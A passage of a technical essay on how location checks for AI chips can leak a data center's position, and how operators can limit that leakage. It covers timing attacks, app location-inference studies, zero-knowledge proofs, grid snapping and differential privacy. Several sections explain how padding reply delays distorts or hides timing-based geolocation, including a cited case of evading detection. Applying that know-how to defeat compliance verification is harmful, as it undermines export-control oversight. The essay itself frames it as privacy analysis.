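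A newer study, *Protecting K-Nearest Neighbor Queries from Location Inference Attacks* (Sun, Fu and colleagues, 2026), tested the list-order attack on stored data. It simulated a service that returns only a ranked list of the 10, 30 or 50 nearest users. The tests used two sets of real check-in records and two artificial ones, with 250 attempts for each combination of data and list length. In most settings, more than 90% of attempts located the target to within 100 m. This is good evidence that a ranking alone is enough to locate a user, but it does not show that any app in use in 2026 is vulnerable.

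### How far a data center resembles an app user

Nobody appears to have published a test of this attack on chip location checks. The app results are the closest available evidence, but a data center differs from a person with a phone in several ways, some of which make the attack easier and some harder.

All of these attacks relied on the attacker claiming false positions, which a verifier using physical landmarks cannot do. This helps the operator, but mainly by making the search more expensive. Argyros and colleagues point out that even if an app could verify its users' positions, an attacker with enough people could send them to the right places. Two people walking toward the target's area at right angles to each other could carry out the search. A verifier can do something similar by renting servers in more cities, and it has years to do so. The operator keeps its advantage only if the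 agreement also fixes the list of landmarks.

An app's server stores a position accurate to about 10 m and bases every coarse answer on it. A landmark has only a round-trip time, and each millisecond of that time corresponds to 100 km of distance. Locating a chip to within 5 m would therefore mean accounting for every delay to within 50 billionths of a second, while an unexplained delay of a tenth of a millisecond adds 10 km. This difference probably helps the operator more than any other, because no number of checks can recover detail that the timings do not contain.

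The search for a data center can also stop at about a square kilometer, while someone looking for an apartment needs to get within a few meters. Stopping there takes about 15 fewer halvings of the search area than narrowing it to a square 5 m wide. A verifier with a list of known sites can tolerate even larger errors. If forty candidates were spread evenly over Malaysia, neighboring sites would be about 90 km apart, so the verifier could still tell many of them apart with timing-based distance estimates that were off by 20 or 30 km. Real data centers tend to cluster, which makes this harder.

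Both advantages disappear if the answers don't come from timing. Suppose a registry holds the exact address and answers questions such as "is this chip inside this region?" The verifier can then choose any region, and the registry bases every answer on the exact position, so the operator is in the same situation as a Hinge user in 2023.

Movement gives people some protection. Argyros and colleagues tested this with simulated travelers whose positions the apps updated every ten seconds. The Swarm attack still came within 10 m of a target moving at 60 km/h in 60% of runs, but movement badly degraded the Facebook attack, which came within 110 m of only 40% of targets moving at 40 km/h. A person can also go home and delete the app, leaving the attacker with an outdated position.

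A data center has none of these defenses, which hurts its operator. The attacker does not have to finish in seconds. The same researchers note that even on an app that forces long delays between questions, an attacker can still identify the places where someone stays for a long time.

**Who controls the server.** The apps could repair their flaws because the companies wanted to protect users from one another. Argyros and colleagues assume the service does not cooperate with the attacker. In a chip location check, the verifier may run the landmarks, or hire the company that does. An operator who wants to hide the site from the verifier therefore cannot count on the verifier's server to discard precise data before calculating an answer. The operator needs a third party it trusts, or a method that lets it keep the precise data to itself.

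**Whether the target notices.** The people in these tests would have seen no sign of an attack, because the questions went to the company's server. On apps that don't require users to be friends, an attacker could also create as many accounts as needed. A data center's operator, by contrast, knows about every timed check and usually knows which organization is asking. It can refuse a check that would narrow the area where the site could be, if the rules allow refusals. But it doesn't know whether a regulator, a chipmaker and an auditor have combined their records of its answers.

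## Does the measurement reveal more than the answer?

Repeating the same question is harmless only if the verifier receives nothing but the answer. In a timed check, the landmark also records the round-trip time, so its log contains an estimate of the distance to the building even if the published answer names only a continent.

The log can hold far more information than the answer, because a yes that the regulator fully expected reveals almost nothing. Suppose the site is equally likely to be at any distance up to 640 km from the landmark, and the timing narrows the distance to a 10 km range. That picks out one of 64 possible ranges, which gives 6 bits of information, equivalent to halving the range of possible distances six times.

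A regulator looking for smugglers has to allow for deliberate delays, but an honest operator usually has no reason to delay its replies, so someone trying to find the operator's site can assume it is not much nearer than the timing suggests.

Verifiers also have a legitimate reason to keep the timings. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, suggests watching for a sudden change in a chip's usual round-trip time, because somebody may have moved the chip. To do this, verifiers need a history of each chip's timings, and that history also helps to locate the site.

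### The fastest of many replies

A single timing is a rough guide to distance because messages wait in queues at busy routers. Queues can only add time, so the smallest of many timings is closest to the true minimum for the route.

Suppose that the added delay follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 ms. Short delays are then common and long ones increasingly rare, and the chance that a delay exceeds t milliseconds is e^(−t). The smallest of n independent delays exceeds t only if all n of them do, which has the probability

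(e^(−t))ⁿ = e^(−nt)

This is another exponential distribution, with a mean of 1/n ms. Since each millisecond of round trip corresponds to 100 km, the expected error shrinks quickly:

| Number of readings | Expected excess of the smallest | As a distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 ms | 100 km |
| 10 | 0.1 ms | 10 km |
| 100 | 0.01 ms | 1 km |
| 520 (weekly for ten years) | 0.002 ms | 0.2 km |

With 100 readings, there is a 95% chance that the smallest is within 0.03 ms, or 3 km, of the true minimum.

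Averaging the readings would work less well than taking the minimum. The average of 100 readings is typically off by 0.1 ms, or 10 km, even if the verifier knows the mean delay exactly and subtracts it. Halving that error takes four times as many readings, while halving the expected error of the minimum takes only twice as many.

Real queues do not follow this formula exactly. Readings taken seconds apart may all be delayed by the same congestion, so a hundred taken in one minute reveal less about the site's location than a hundred spread over months. A compliance program spreads its readings over months, so this effect gives the operator little protection.

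### Detours and processing time

The shortest time measured over repeated checks approaches the minimum for the route, which is rarely a straight line. IAPS gives the example of a message from Moscow to a server in New York, which might pass through St. Petersburg, Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki before crossing the Atlantic. The cities are about 7,500 km apart, but the message travels 11,050 km. If the reply takes the same route, even a perfect measurement with no queuing delay can only show that the server is within 11,050 km of Moscow, however often the check is repeated.

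Some routes give much looser limits. According to IAPS, a round trip between Seoul and Shanghai takes about 356 ms on average, slightly longer than one between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away. A 356 ms round trip gives a distance limit of 35,600 km, which doesn't rule out anywhere on Earth.

Repeating the check also doesn't remove the time the chip takes to compute its signature. If that always takes at least half a millisecond, it adds 50 km to every estimate. This error is easier to remove than the error from a detour, because the verifier can time an identical chip next to a landmark and subtract the result.

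The verifier can correct for detours by having the landmarks time messages to one another over known distances, which shows how much longer than a straight line the routes in a region tend to be. If messages there usually take 1.5 times as long as they would over a straight fiber, a round trip of 3 ms suggests a distance of about 200 km, although the physical limit is 300 km. The correction is right only on average, so an unusual route still produces an error.

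### How accurate timing is in practice

IAPS estimates that timing methods are precise to roughly 10 to 1,000 km, depending on the method and the landmarks. It cites a 2023 study that achieved a median error below 10 km with excellent landmark coverage.

Location checks are much more accurate and faster when landmarks are nearby. *GeoFINDR* (2025) tests a system that checks where a cloud provider's machines are, using landmarks from RIPE Atlas, a network of small measuring devices that volunteers host. With landmarks in the Paris area, the system came within 22.1 km of the true position in 34 seconds. Without them, the error rose to 303.8 km and the check took more than six minutes.

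Even without the Paris landmarks, *GeoFINDR* could detect false claims about a machine's location. Those claims were off by more than 3,400 km on average, so a measurement error of a few hundred kilometers hardly mattered. A verifier that wants to know only whether chips have gone to another continent therefore doesn't need landmarks close to the site. Detecting whether chips have crossed a nearby border is harder, so IAPS recommends denser coverage in places such as East Asia.

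An error of 22 km gives a circle of about 1,500 km², compared with 20,000 km² for the 50-mile circle that advocates describe. The smaller circle is often enough to identify a site from a list of known data centers, though it is too large to pinpoint a building on open land.

A landmark very close to the site needs no calibration. If a reply arrives after 0.2 ms, the chip is within 20 km, whatever route the message took. Avellar and Grunewald propose putting landmarks in or near major data-center hubs, where they would reveal the most. IAPS favors many landmarks near areas of interest because they make cheating harder, and notes that they might allow verification at the level of an individual data center. It mentions the loss of privacy only in a footnote. Security and secrecy conflict because the landmarks that are best for catching smugglers also locate honest operators most precisely.

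### Matching a list of delays

A verifier with many landmarks can record the delays from each landmark to machines in known places, then look for the place whose delays most resemble the chip's, without converting any delays to distances. This idea goes back to GeoPing, which Venkata Padmanabhan and Lakshminarayanan Subramanian published in 2001. A detour that would spoil a distance estimate does no harm if traffic to nearby machines takes the same detour, because it lengthens both sets of delays.

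Later versions use probabilities. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), which discusses the method for AI chips, describes using past measurements to estimate how likely each landmark's reading would be at each possible location. The verifier then chooses the location where the full set of readings would be most likely.

A simpler, related method uses "latency neighbors", which are machines on a traced route with nearly the same round-trip times. If the position of one is known, the other is probably close by. *Locating and Enumerating Anycast* (2026) reports that Dan and colleagues achieved a median error of 10.1 km this way. They allowed neighbors to differ by up to 3 ms, which could put them 300 km apart. The median error was probably much smaller than that because network equipment clusters in cities. With stricter limits, the median error fell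 further, but the method located fewer machines.

Matching also weakens an obvious defense, which is to delay every reply by the same amount. In this invented example, the operator adds 5 ms to all replies, and the verifier has earlier recordings from three towns:

| Town | Recorded delays to landmarks A, B and C | Chip's delays minus the town's |
|---|---|---|
| P | 4.0, 9.0, 12.0 ms | 8.1, 1.4, 3.0 ms |
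| Q | 7.0, 5.5, 10.0 ms | 5.1, 4.9, 5.0 ms |
| R | 10.0, 8.0, 4.5 ms | 2.1, 2.4, 10.5 ms |

The chip's delays are 12.1, 10.4 and 15.0 ms. They exceed those of town Q by almost exactly the same amount at every landmark. The simplest explanation is that the chip is near Q and something adds 5 ms to each reply. The defense seems to work only if the delays are treated just as distance limits, which give circles with radii of more than 1,000 km.

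Removing a local delay is less reliable on real networks. *Empirically Measuring Data Localization in the EU* (2025) tried to remove it at the measuring end by subtracting the delay to the first router from the delay for the whole journey. This was possible for 385 of 522 measurements. In 130 others, the first router appeared to take longer to reply than the final destination, possibly because home routers are slow to generate such replies. Comparing landmarks, as in the table, avoids this problem but needs good recordings from places near the site.

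### Choosing a different delay for each landmark

The operator can do better by adjusting the delay so that each landmark always measures the same total. Suppose a landmark accepts any reply within 2.5 ms and the true minimum is 0.7 ms. The operator holds each reply for 1.7 ms, so the fastest of a thousand still takes 2.4 ms. This reveals little more than that the chip is within 240 km. If the operator brings the total to 2.4 ms for every landmark within range, the list of delays no longer resembles the list for any particular place.

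Cheaters can also add delay to mislead a verifier that estimates a chip's position. IAPS cites a 2010 study in which added delays moved a target's apparent position by up to 1,000 km, with a 74% chance of escaping detection. Added delay doesn't help a cheater against a fixed time limit, because it can only make a chip look farther away. A regulator that only needs to know that a chip is "within 250 km" could therefore let operators add delay without weakening security, although the regulator would find it harder to notice when a chip has moved.

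Padding protects only the check itself. The landmark's host also learns the site's internet address, and anyone with that address can try to time the site in other ways. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes such a measurement on the network of the location-data company IPinfo. More than 1,300 servers in over 600 cities timed replies from a list of public diagnostic servers, and the researchers intersected the resulting circles to get one area for each target. An operator can stop its own equipment from replying to strangers, but it may have no control over whether its internet provider's nearest router replies. To hide the address, it would have to send the chip's messages through a relay elsewhere, which adds delay and may cause the chip to fail the check.

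### Keeping the timings from the verifier

Hardware on the chip's side can do the timing instead and report only that the site is in the permitted region. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes running such checks on a sealed processor beside the AI chip.

The exchange of messages can still reveal the chip's distance to the landmark. The chip can send a random number, start its clock and wait for the landmark's signed reply. The landmark receives one message and sends one, which is not enough for it to measure a round trip. But many internet connections begin with a handshake in which each side acknowledges the other's messages, and a landmark can time those acknowledgments. In another design IAPS describes, the chip includes the current time in its message, so a landmark with an accurate clock can work out the distance from that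 message alone.

The operator also has to watch who sets the rules inside the sealed processor. Petrie and colleagues want the design to be open source, so an operator could check that it keeps the distances secret. But they also suggest that the processor might have to install new firmware every three months, and that anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states might set its rules. If an update changes the permitted region, the next truthful yes-or-no answer may rule out locations that earlier answers did not.

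Without special hardware, the operator and the regulator can appoint an intermediary to collect the timings, work out the answer and delete the rest. Richardson (2026), in *Geographic Attestation Results*, proposes a standard format for passing on only the geographic conclusion. The format alone does not keep the answer coarse, because the conclusion can be a country, a subdivision of a country or a city.

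An intermediary is cheap, but the operator cannot check that it has deleted the timings. A court order or a break-in could also expose them before deletion. In *Privacy Framework for Remote ATtestation procedureS*, Ounsworth and Tschofenig (2026) warn of "coercive uses" of attestation, in which a malicious verifier uses the procedure to extract information a device would not otherwise disclose. That information includes conclusions the verifier draws from the evidence, which would cover a position calculated from timings.

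### What a zero-knowledge proof hides

A zero-knowledge proof convinces the verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else, so the operator can keep its coordinates secret from everyone, including an intermediary. *Zero-Knowledge Location Privacy via Accurate Floating-Point SNARKs* (Ernstberger, Zhang and colleagues) presents such a proof for positions on a map of hexagonal cells.

They use H3, a grid that the ride-hailing company Uber developed. It has 16 levels of detail. The coarsest divides the Earth into 122 cells of about 4 million km² each, and each finer level reduces the area of a cell to about a seventh. The proof works in three steps:

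1. The prover chooses a level and announces the cell that contains its position.
2. The prover's computer converts the secret latitude and longitude into a cell at that level, and produces a proof that it did the conversion correctly and got the announced cell.
3. The verifier checks the proof against the announced cell without seeing the coordinates.

Producing a proof took 0.26 seconds on an ordinary cloud server, and checking one took about 1.5 ms. Most of the technical work went into exact arithmetic, because a small rounding error near an edge can put a site in the wrong cell. The researchers' tests often failed from level 3 onward with a simpler number format, but all passed with the double-precision format that H3 uses.

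The proof hides the data center's exact coordinates but reveals which cell it is in. At level 4, a cell covers about 1,700 km², so the verifier learns more than it would from a 50-mile circle. At level 8, a cell covers about 0.7 km², and a single proof is enough to identify the building. Each additional level reveals log2 7, or about 2.8, more bits of information about the location.

The proof also does not show where the coordinates came from, so a dishonest operator could enter false ones. Ernstberger and colleagues suggest three sources of trustworthy coordinates: reports from Apple's network for finding lost devices, signed satellite signals, and a location service whose replies a third party certifies. They built none of these, and they note that an accomplice elsewhere could forward satellite signals to the prover.

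Timings from landmarks could be a fourth source. Each landmark would sign its measurement, and the operator would prove to the regulator that the signed timings place the chip in the permitted region, without revealing the timings. Each landmark's host would still have its own timings, so the scheme protects an operator only if the hosts do not share their records with the regulator or with one another.

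*Private Proofs of When and Where* (2026) addresses the more general problem of proving a position without revealing anything extra about the locations of those involved. It mentions proving that a GPU is in a U.S. data center as one use. Its definition of privacy lets the proof reveal whatever the application requires, which in a location check is the answer about the region.

No zero-knowledge proof can remove this exception, because the verifier has to learn that the statement is true. If the operator proves that its site is in regions R₁, R₂ and R₃, the site must be in

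F ∩ R₁ ∩ R₂ ∩ R₃

Three ordinary yes answers would leave the same feasible area. A site outside a region cannot produce a valid proof that it is inside, so the verifier can treat a failure as a no, unless the operator may also refuse for other reasons. The 23 questions that located the hypothetical American data center to within 1 km² would work just as well if every answer came with a perfect proof.

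Two proofs can together narrow a site down to a much smaller area than either does alone. Suppose one customer requires its data to stay in Germany, and another requires its data to stay within 350 km of Paris. Both zones cover more than 350,000 km², but they overlap only in a strip along Germany's western border that is about 2% of the area of either. A site that satisfies both customers must be in that strip. If every proof instead uses the same cell of the same grid, further proofs reveal nothing new.

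### The draft standard for geofencing

Engineers have begun to turn such proofs into a standard for servers. *Privacy Preserving Verifiable Geofencing with Residency Proofs for Sovereign Workloads* (Krishnan, Smith and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way for a machine to show that it is inside an approved zone. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Its authors work at companies including Intel, Oracle and JPMorgan Chase.

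In this design, a security chip in the server signs its own public key, a digital fingerprint of the machine's attestation software, a fresh random number, the time, and a fingerprint of the location data. The location data can be plain coordinates or a zero-knowledge proof that the machine is in the zone. One signature covers all of these, so nobody can attach an old location to a new software fingerprint.

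Version 04, from March 2026, tells implementers to prefer "in-zone" proofs where policy permits. It doesn't specify how to choose between exact coordinates, a coarse location and a proof, and it sets no limit on how many zones a verifier may ask about or how much the proofs may reveal together.

*Verifiable Proof of Environment Attestation Profile* (Krishnan, Smith and colleagues, 2026) replaced that draft under a new name. In version 03, dated June 13, 2026, Krishnan, Smith and colleagues repeat the preference for in-zone proofs but make an exception for servers in known data centers. They consider the location of such a server typically not sensitive, recommend plain coordinates and call the extra work of a proof unnecessary. That is reasonable for a campus already on public maps under its operator's name. An operator with an unlisted site, or one that wants to hide which chips are in which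 building, would have to insist on proofs.

The successor does not limit accumulation either, and parts of its design would make proofs easier to combine. Every bundle carries the security chip's public key, so a verifier can tell which proofs concern the same machine until the operator changes the key. An optional audit log lets a regulator confirm that no past bundle is missing. An administrator or someone in the supply chain provides the zones, and the draft does not prevent a new zone from cutting across an old one.

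## What do fixed landmarks and region boundaries achieve?

The operator and the verifier can avoid the danger of new zones by agreeing on every question before the first check. They list each landmark, distance limit and region boundary, and the verifier may ask only the questions on the list. On a map, the distance limits and region boundaries divide the country into cells. Two sites in the same cell are on the same side of every line, so every question on the list has the same answer for both. Exact answers therefore cannot show where a site is within its cell, no matter how often or in what order the verifier asks.

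### Counting the cells

One circle makes two cells, its inside and its outside. A second circle can cross the first at no more than two points. Those points divide the new circle into two arcs, and each arc splits an existing cell in two, which makes four cells. In general, the nth circle can cross each of the n − 1 earlier circles twice, so it has at most 2(n − 1) arcs and adds at most 2(n − 1) cells. The total is at most:

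2 + 2(1 + 2 + … + (n − 1)) = n² − n + 2

According to MathWorld's *Plane Division by Circles*, the number of cells reaches this maximum when every pair of circles crosses at two points and no three circles pass through the same point.

A fixed list with N possible combinations of answers reveals at most log2 N bits on average. The table compares this with adaptive questions, each of which can halve the feasible area.

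| Circles or questions | Most cells from fixed circles | Most bits on average, fixed circles | Most bits on average, adaptive questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 14 | 3.8 | 4 |
| 10 | 92 | 6.5 | 10 |
| 20 | 382 | 8.6 | 20 |
| 100 | 9,902 | 13.3 | 100 |

With up to three circles, fixing the list may not protect the operator at all, because three circles can overlap to create a region for each of the eight combinations of yes and no answers. With four or more, some combinations are impossible, and their share grows quickly as circles are added. On the 8 million km² example map of the United States, ten fixed circles leave an average of at least 87,000 km² for each possible combination of answers, while ten halvings leave 7,800 km². Bringing the average down to 1 km² would take at least 2,829 fixed circles, compared with 23 adaptive questions.

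This protection depends on the shape of the regions as well as on the fixed list. Suppose a region may consist of many separate strips. The verifier divides the example map into 4,096 columns, each just under 1 km wide, and numbers them in binary. Its first question covers all the columns whose first digit is 1, its second covers those whose second digit is 1, and so on. The verifier needs twelve questions to identify the column and eleven more to identify the row. It can write down all 23 in advance and still locate the site to within 1 km². An agreement should therefore allow only simple shapes.

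A landmark with several distance limits counts as several circles, so three landmarks that each have limits of 100, 200, 300 and 400 km contribute twelve circles in total. Circles around the same landmark never cross, so these twelve make at most 98 cells instead of the 134 that the formula allows. But a landmark that records round-trip times to a hundredth of a millisecond effectively has a circle at every kilometer.

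National borders are irregular and can cross a circle many times, so the formula does not cover them. The parties can still overlay the boundaries on a digital map and count the combinations directly.

### The smallest cell

A short list of landmarks can still produce a tiny cell. If two landmarks are 158 km apart, circles with a radius of 80 km (about 50 miles) around them overlap in a sliver 2 km wide and 25 km long, with an area of 34 km². Two yes-or-no questions reveal at most 2 bits on average, but for a site in the sliver, the two yes answers reveal almost 18 bits because they reduce the feasible area from 8 million km² to 34 km².

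The parties should therefore find the smallest cell before they adopt a list. If that cell is too small, they can move a boundary or drop one, which merges the cells on either side. In this example, replacing one landmark with another 3 km farther away would remove the sliver.

Choosing region boundaries also requires counting the candidate sites in each cell. If m of a country's N candidate sites share a cell, the answers reveal log2(N/m) bits to an observer who has the list of candidates. With forty equally likely candidates and at least five in every occupied cell, the answers reveal at most 3 bits about a listed site's location, however many checks the site answers.

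An operator whose site is not on public maps also needs its cell to have a minimum area. If the cell contains no listed data center, anyone who sees the answers can tell that the site is unlisted and which cell to search.

The test has to cover every cell, not just the one that contains the operator's site. If the operator objects only to lists that would expose its own position, each objection is a clue to where the site is. The parties could avoid this with a general rule that anyone can apply without knowing the site's location, such as rejecting any list with a cell under 10,000 km² or a cell that contains between one and four known data centers.

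### Grid snapping

Grid snapping is a stronger rule that protects the site even when the verifier chooses new questions as it goes. The parties divide the map into a fixed grid and replace the site's true position with a fixed point in its cell before they calculate anything else. Every question then has the same answer for all sites in a cell, so no series of questions can distinguish between them. A region can have any shape, but in effect it always consists of whole cells.

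If the cells are 100 km squares, the example map has 800 of them. The verifier can find the right one with about ten questions, which reveal 9.6 bits on average if every cell is equally likely. Further questions reveal nothing more about the site's location.

Argyros and colleagues calculated that if a target is at a random point in a square cell, an attacker's best guess, the center, is off by an average of 0.38 times the cell's side length. For a 100 km cell, the average error is 38 km and the maximum, at the corners, is 71 km. A square with the same area as a circle with a 50-mile radius is 142 km wide, which gives an average error of 54 km. Outside knowledge can reduce these errors, so a grid cell needs the same check for candidate sites as any other cell.

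Grid snapping made the attacks on Facebook and Foursquare far less accurate. After both companies adopted it, Argyros and colleagues ran the attack another 100 times on each service, and fewer than 30% of the runs came within 100 m of the target, whereas nearly all had come within 30 m before the change. A grid cannot prevent every close guess, since a target may be near the center of its cell.

In a study of dating apps, Dhondt and colleagues found that Tinder moves each user's location to the center of a mile-wide cell, while LOVOO moves it to the right-hand side of a kilometer-wide one. Either point works because it reveals only which cell the user is in. But neither cell is large enough to hide a big data center.

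Cells can vary in size. Apps that use only the nearest town have small cells where towns are close together and large ones in the countryside. A grid for data centers could also have larger cells where there are fewer candidate sites.

Snapping makes some answers wrong. With 100 km squares, the distance from a landmark can be off by as much as 71 km, and a cell that straddles a border can put a site in the wrong country. The parties can prevent the second error by cutting the grid along national borders and merging small leftover pieces with a neighboring cell in the same country.

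If the verifier can choose among several grid sizes, the smallest determines how much privacy the operator has. Argyros and colleagues make this point about systems with several grid sizes, in which an attacker can start with the largest cells and move to smaller ones. In the hexagonal grid H3, answers at two sizes can narrow a site even further, to part of a small cell, because hexagons do not divide exactly into smaller hexagons and the edges of large cells cut across small ones. An agreement should therefore specify one grid size for all checks.

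### Who does the snapping?

The snapping has to happen before the verifier receives anything, because a verifier that promises to round the result afterward still has the timing.

Argyros and colleagues point out that app users can protect themselves by having their phones send a rounded position. A data center operator can similarly declare a grid cell, but the declaration doesn't prove that the site is there. The operator could add a zero-knowledge proof like the one Ernstberger and colleagues built, but the verifier would still need a reason to trust the coordinates used in it.

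The operator could also snap the timings by delaying its replies. For each landmark, it would reply as if the site were at the point in its cell farthest from that landmark. Suppose the site is 300 km from the landmark and the farthest corner of the cell is 360 km away. A round trip from that corner takes at least 3.6 ms, and detours and processing might bring it to 6 ms. The operator holds every reply until 6 ms have passed. Any other site in the cell would do the same, so the timing reveals only the cell. However, the delay also loosens the verifier's distance limit, because a 6 ms reply proves only that the chip is within 600 km of the landmark.

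This works only if the 6 ms comes from a published formula for the whole cell. If the operator bases it on the delay it measures, the total again depends on the site's location. Congestion must also be rare enough that almost every reply is ready in time, because late replies could reveal information about the route.

Whoever snaps a position calculated from timings to a cell should do it once and keep the result until the chips move. Otherwise, measurement errors could assign a site near a cell's edge to that cell one month and to the neighboring cell the next, revealing that the site is close to their shared edge.

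### Boundaries drawn around the secret

Fitness apps show how a boundary can reveal the place it is supposed to hide when it depends on that place. Strava and similar apps publish maps of their users' runs and rides. To keep home addresses private, they let users set up a privacy zone, originally a circle centered on the address. Other users saw each route start or end at the edge of the circle.

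Three points on a circle are enough to find its center. Hassan, Hussain and Bates (2018), in *Analysis of Privacy Protections in Fitness Tracking Social Networks*, used this to search for the hidden addresses of Strava users. Strava offered only five radii for the circle hiding each address, from an eighth to five eighths of a mile. For each pair of route ends and each radius, their program calculated where the center would be. It rejected circles that had a visible route end well inside them, and accepted a center only if at least three route ends were consistent with it.

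The program found a center for 84% of the 432,022 people who used a privacy zone in May 2016, and for 95.1% of those with at least three partly hidden routes. The researchers had no true addresses to check these centers against. In a separate test with artificial zones around known places, the program was right for 96.6% of users.

In another test, Hassan and colleagues found that larger circles did not make the center harder to find when enough of the edge was visible. The success rate still fell from 99% for the smallest radius to 46% for the largest, because the largest circles often hid entire routes.

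Strava and some other services then shifted each circle by a random amount, so that the address was no longer at the center. Dhondt, Le Pochat and colleagues still found addresses in *A Run a Day Won't Keep the Hacker Away* (2022). Strava published the full length of each route, so an attacker could subtract the visible part to get the distance traveled inside the circle. The attacker then used a street map to find where a route covering that distance inside the circle could have started, and looked for the place that best fitted several routes.

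In tests on 1.4 million Strava activities, this attack succeeded for 85% of zones with a radius of 200 m and 39% of zones with a radius of 1,600 m. In the smaller zones, it typically ruled out 92% of the possible addresses. Rounding the published distances was a better defense than shifting the circle. For zones with a radius of 400 m, rounding to about 500 m was enough to stop the attack.

If an export license permits chips "within 50 miles" of the building's own address, anyone who learns the edge of that circle can find the site at its center. The center should instead be a landmark, city or grid point chosen without reference to the site. The verifier should also ask every site in a country the same questions, because a list tailored to one site is a clue to its position. As with the route lengths on Strava, even a well-chosen boundary offers little protection if the verifier also gets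 the timings.

### When a boundary moves

Dhondt and colleagues warn that redrawing a privacy zone may help an attacker, because routes then cross its edge at new places. Moving the boundary of a permitted region can similarly expose a data center.

Suppose a country of 330,000 km², about the size of Malaysia, allows AI chips everywhere, then bans them from a belt 20 km deep and 150 km long along one border. A site whose answer changes from yes to no must be in the belt, which covers 3,000 km². The no reveals 6.8 bits about its location. For a site elsewhere, the answer stays yes and reveals only 0.01 bits.

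The operator gains little by refusing the second check, since a refusal just after the change suggests that the site is in the belt. Withdrawing the old rule doesn't help either, because the earlier "yes" answer is still true unless the chips have moved.

Before changing a boundary, the parties should overlay the new one on the old one and test the areas between them as they would any other cell. If both boundaries follow the same grid, each area between them contains at least one whole cell.

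Redrawing a region's boundary narrows down the site even if each new position is random. Suppose an intermediary knows the site and publishes a new 100 km square around it every year, each time in a random position. The first square leaves a feasible area of 10,000 km². After n squares, the nearest edge on each side of the site is on average 100/(n + 1) km away, so the overlap is on average 200/(n + 1) km wide in each direction. Ten squares leave an overlap that averages about 18 km in each direction, or 330 km². A random square can protect the site only if the intermediary draws it once and keeps it.

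### When two governments draw boundaries

Two landmark lists can each pass the test for small cells and still expose a site together. If the country that exports the chips and the country that hosts them each use ten circles, each list makes at most 92 cells. Anyone with both sets of answers has twenty circles, which can make up to 382 cells. This can happen even if the governments don't cooperate, because one chipmaker may run the landmarks for both.

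Grids have the same problem if they don't line up. Suppose both governments use 100 km squares, but one grid is shifted 5 km east and 5 km north of the other. Together, the grids cut each square into four pieces. The largest covers 9,025 km² and contains about 90% of sites, assuming sites are evenly spread. Two strips of 475 km² each contain most of the rest. The last piece covers only 25 km² and contains one site in 400.

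If the grids were half a cell apart instead, all four pieces would cover 2,500 km². Every site would lose 2 bits, but none would end up in a tiny corner. Having both governments use the same published grid is better still, because the second set of answers then cannot divide a cell any further. If they cannot agree on a grid, the second government to act can test its boundaries against the first government's, if those have been published.

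### Very small countries

In a very small country, confirming that a data center is inside the border can reveal too much about its location. Singapore covers about 740 km², less than 4% of the area of a 50-mile circle. A verifier that could ask further questions could narrow the site to less than 1 km² by halving the area ten times. Singapore is a relevant example because Avellar and Grunewald name it, along with Thailand and Malaysia, as a place with a high risk of chip diversion.

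Singapore has dozens of data centers, so a check confirming that chips are in Singapore does not by itself identify the building. A much larger country offers less protection if only one of its data centers has enough power for the chips.

The verifier could combine a small country with its neighbor and ask whether a chip is "in Singapore or peninsular Malaysia". That region would be large enough to hide the site, but the answer would not show whether the chip had crossed from one country to the other. This is a reasonable compromise if the export rules treat both countries alike. If they don't, the verifier needs to know which country the chip is in, and the operator has to accept revealing roughly where its site is.

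### What the verifier gives up

Fixed landmarks and boundaries make smuggling harder to detect. A verifier that becomes suspicious of a site cannot add a landmark nearby, and a smuggler who has read the list knows how far chips can move without changing any answer. In a grid of 100 km squares, chips could move more than 100 km. A short list also rules out the dense networks of landmarks that Avellar and Grunewald recommend near high-risk countries. They also warn that an adversary could take control of a landmark, and the verifier would then need a replacement.

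The parties can prepare for this by publishing a reserve list of extra landmarks and boundaries at the start, and testing for small cells as if the verifier had already used all of them. The operator then doesn't have to judge whether a suspicion is genuine, because it has already accepted everything the reserve questions could reveal. But adding ten reserve circles to ten regular ones raises the maximum number of cells from 92 to 382, so the parties may have to use fewer regular circles to keep the cells large. Any question outside both lists would need its own limit.

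An inspection can settle a suspicion without adding a boundary, but it gives the inspector the exact address. Under the procedure that Avellar and Grunewald propose, auditors would also upload location-tagged photographs to a database that BIS manages, which would put the address on file. Remote inspections would have the same problem, since the cameras would embed their location in the video. An operator could ask the inspector to keep the coordinates out of the database and report only that the chips are in the permitted region.

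Avellar and Grunewald also suggest random return requests, which could reveal less. The regulator picks a few chips by serial number, and the operator has perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby U.S. embassy or consulate. If the chips arrive on time, they were probably in the country when the request came. To stop operators from shipping chips from a prohibited location, the regulator could require an established courier such as FedEx or DHL. The courier's records would then include the pickup address, unless the operator first drove the chips to a depot in another city.

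## Does random noise in the answers help?

Fixed boundaries and grids limit what the verifier can learn, but every exact answer still permanently rules out some places. With random noise, an answer may be false, so it makes some places less likely without ruling any out, and the operator can plausibly deny what the answer seems to show.

### Noise in a single answer

Differential privacy limits how much a noisy answer can reveal. Erlingsson, Pihur and Korolova (2014), in *RAPPOR*, give the standard definition. A randomized procedure A is ε-differentially private if, for any two secret values v₁ and v₂ and any set R of possible outputs,

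P(A(v₁) ∈ R) ≤ e^ε × P(A(v₂) ∈ R)

In a location check, v₁ and v₂ are two places where the site could be, and e is about 2.718. If epsilon (ε) is close to zero, any answer is almost as likely from v₁ as from v₂. If the verifier thought the two places equally likely before the check, it can afterward consider one at most e^ε times as likely as the other. The same factor limits how much the odds can change, whatever the verifier knew beforehand.

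Randomized response is the simplest way to meet this definition for a yes-or-no question. Survey researchers developed it in the 1960s for sensitive topics. The respondent secretly flips a coin and tells the truth if it lands tails. If it lands heads, the respondent flips again and says yes for heads and no for tails. The answer is true 75% of the time. Someone whose true answer is yes is therefore three times as likely to say yes as someone whose true answer is no, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1.

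A weighted coin can give any other value of ε. The respondent tells the truth with the probability

e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

and otherwise gives the opposite answer. *Composition Theorems for Multiple Differential Privacy Constraints* (2026) uses this version in a proof about combining answers with different epsilons. The last column of the table assumes that the question splits the possible sites evenly, so an exact answer would give 1 bit.

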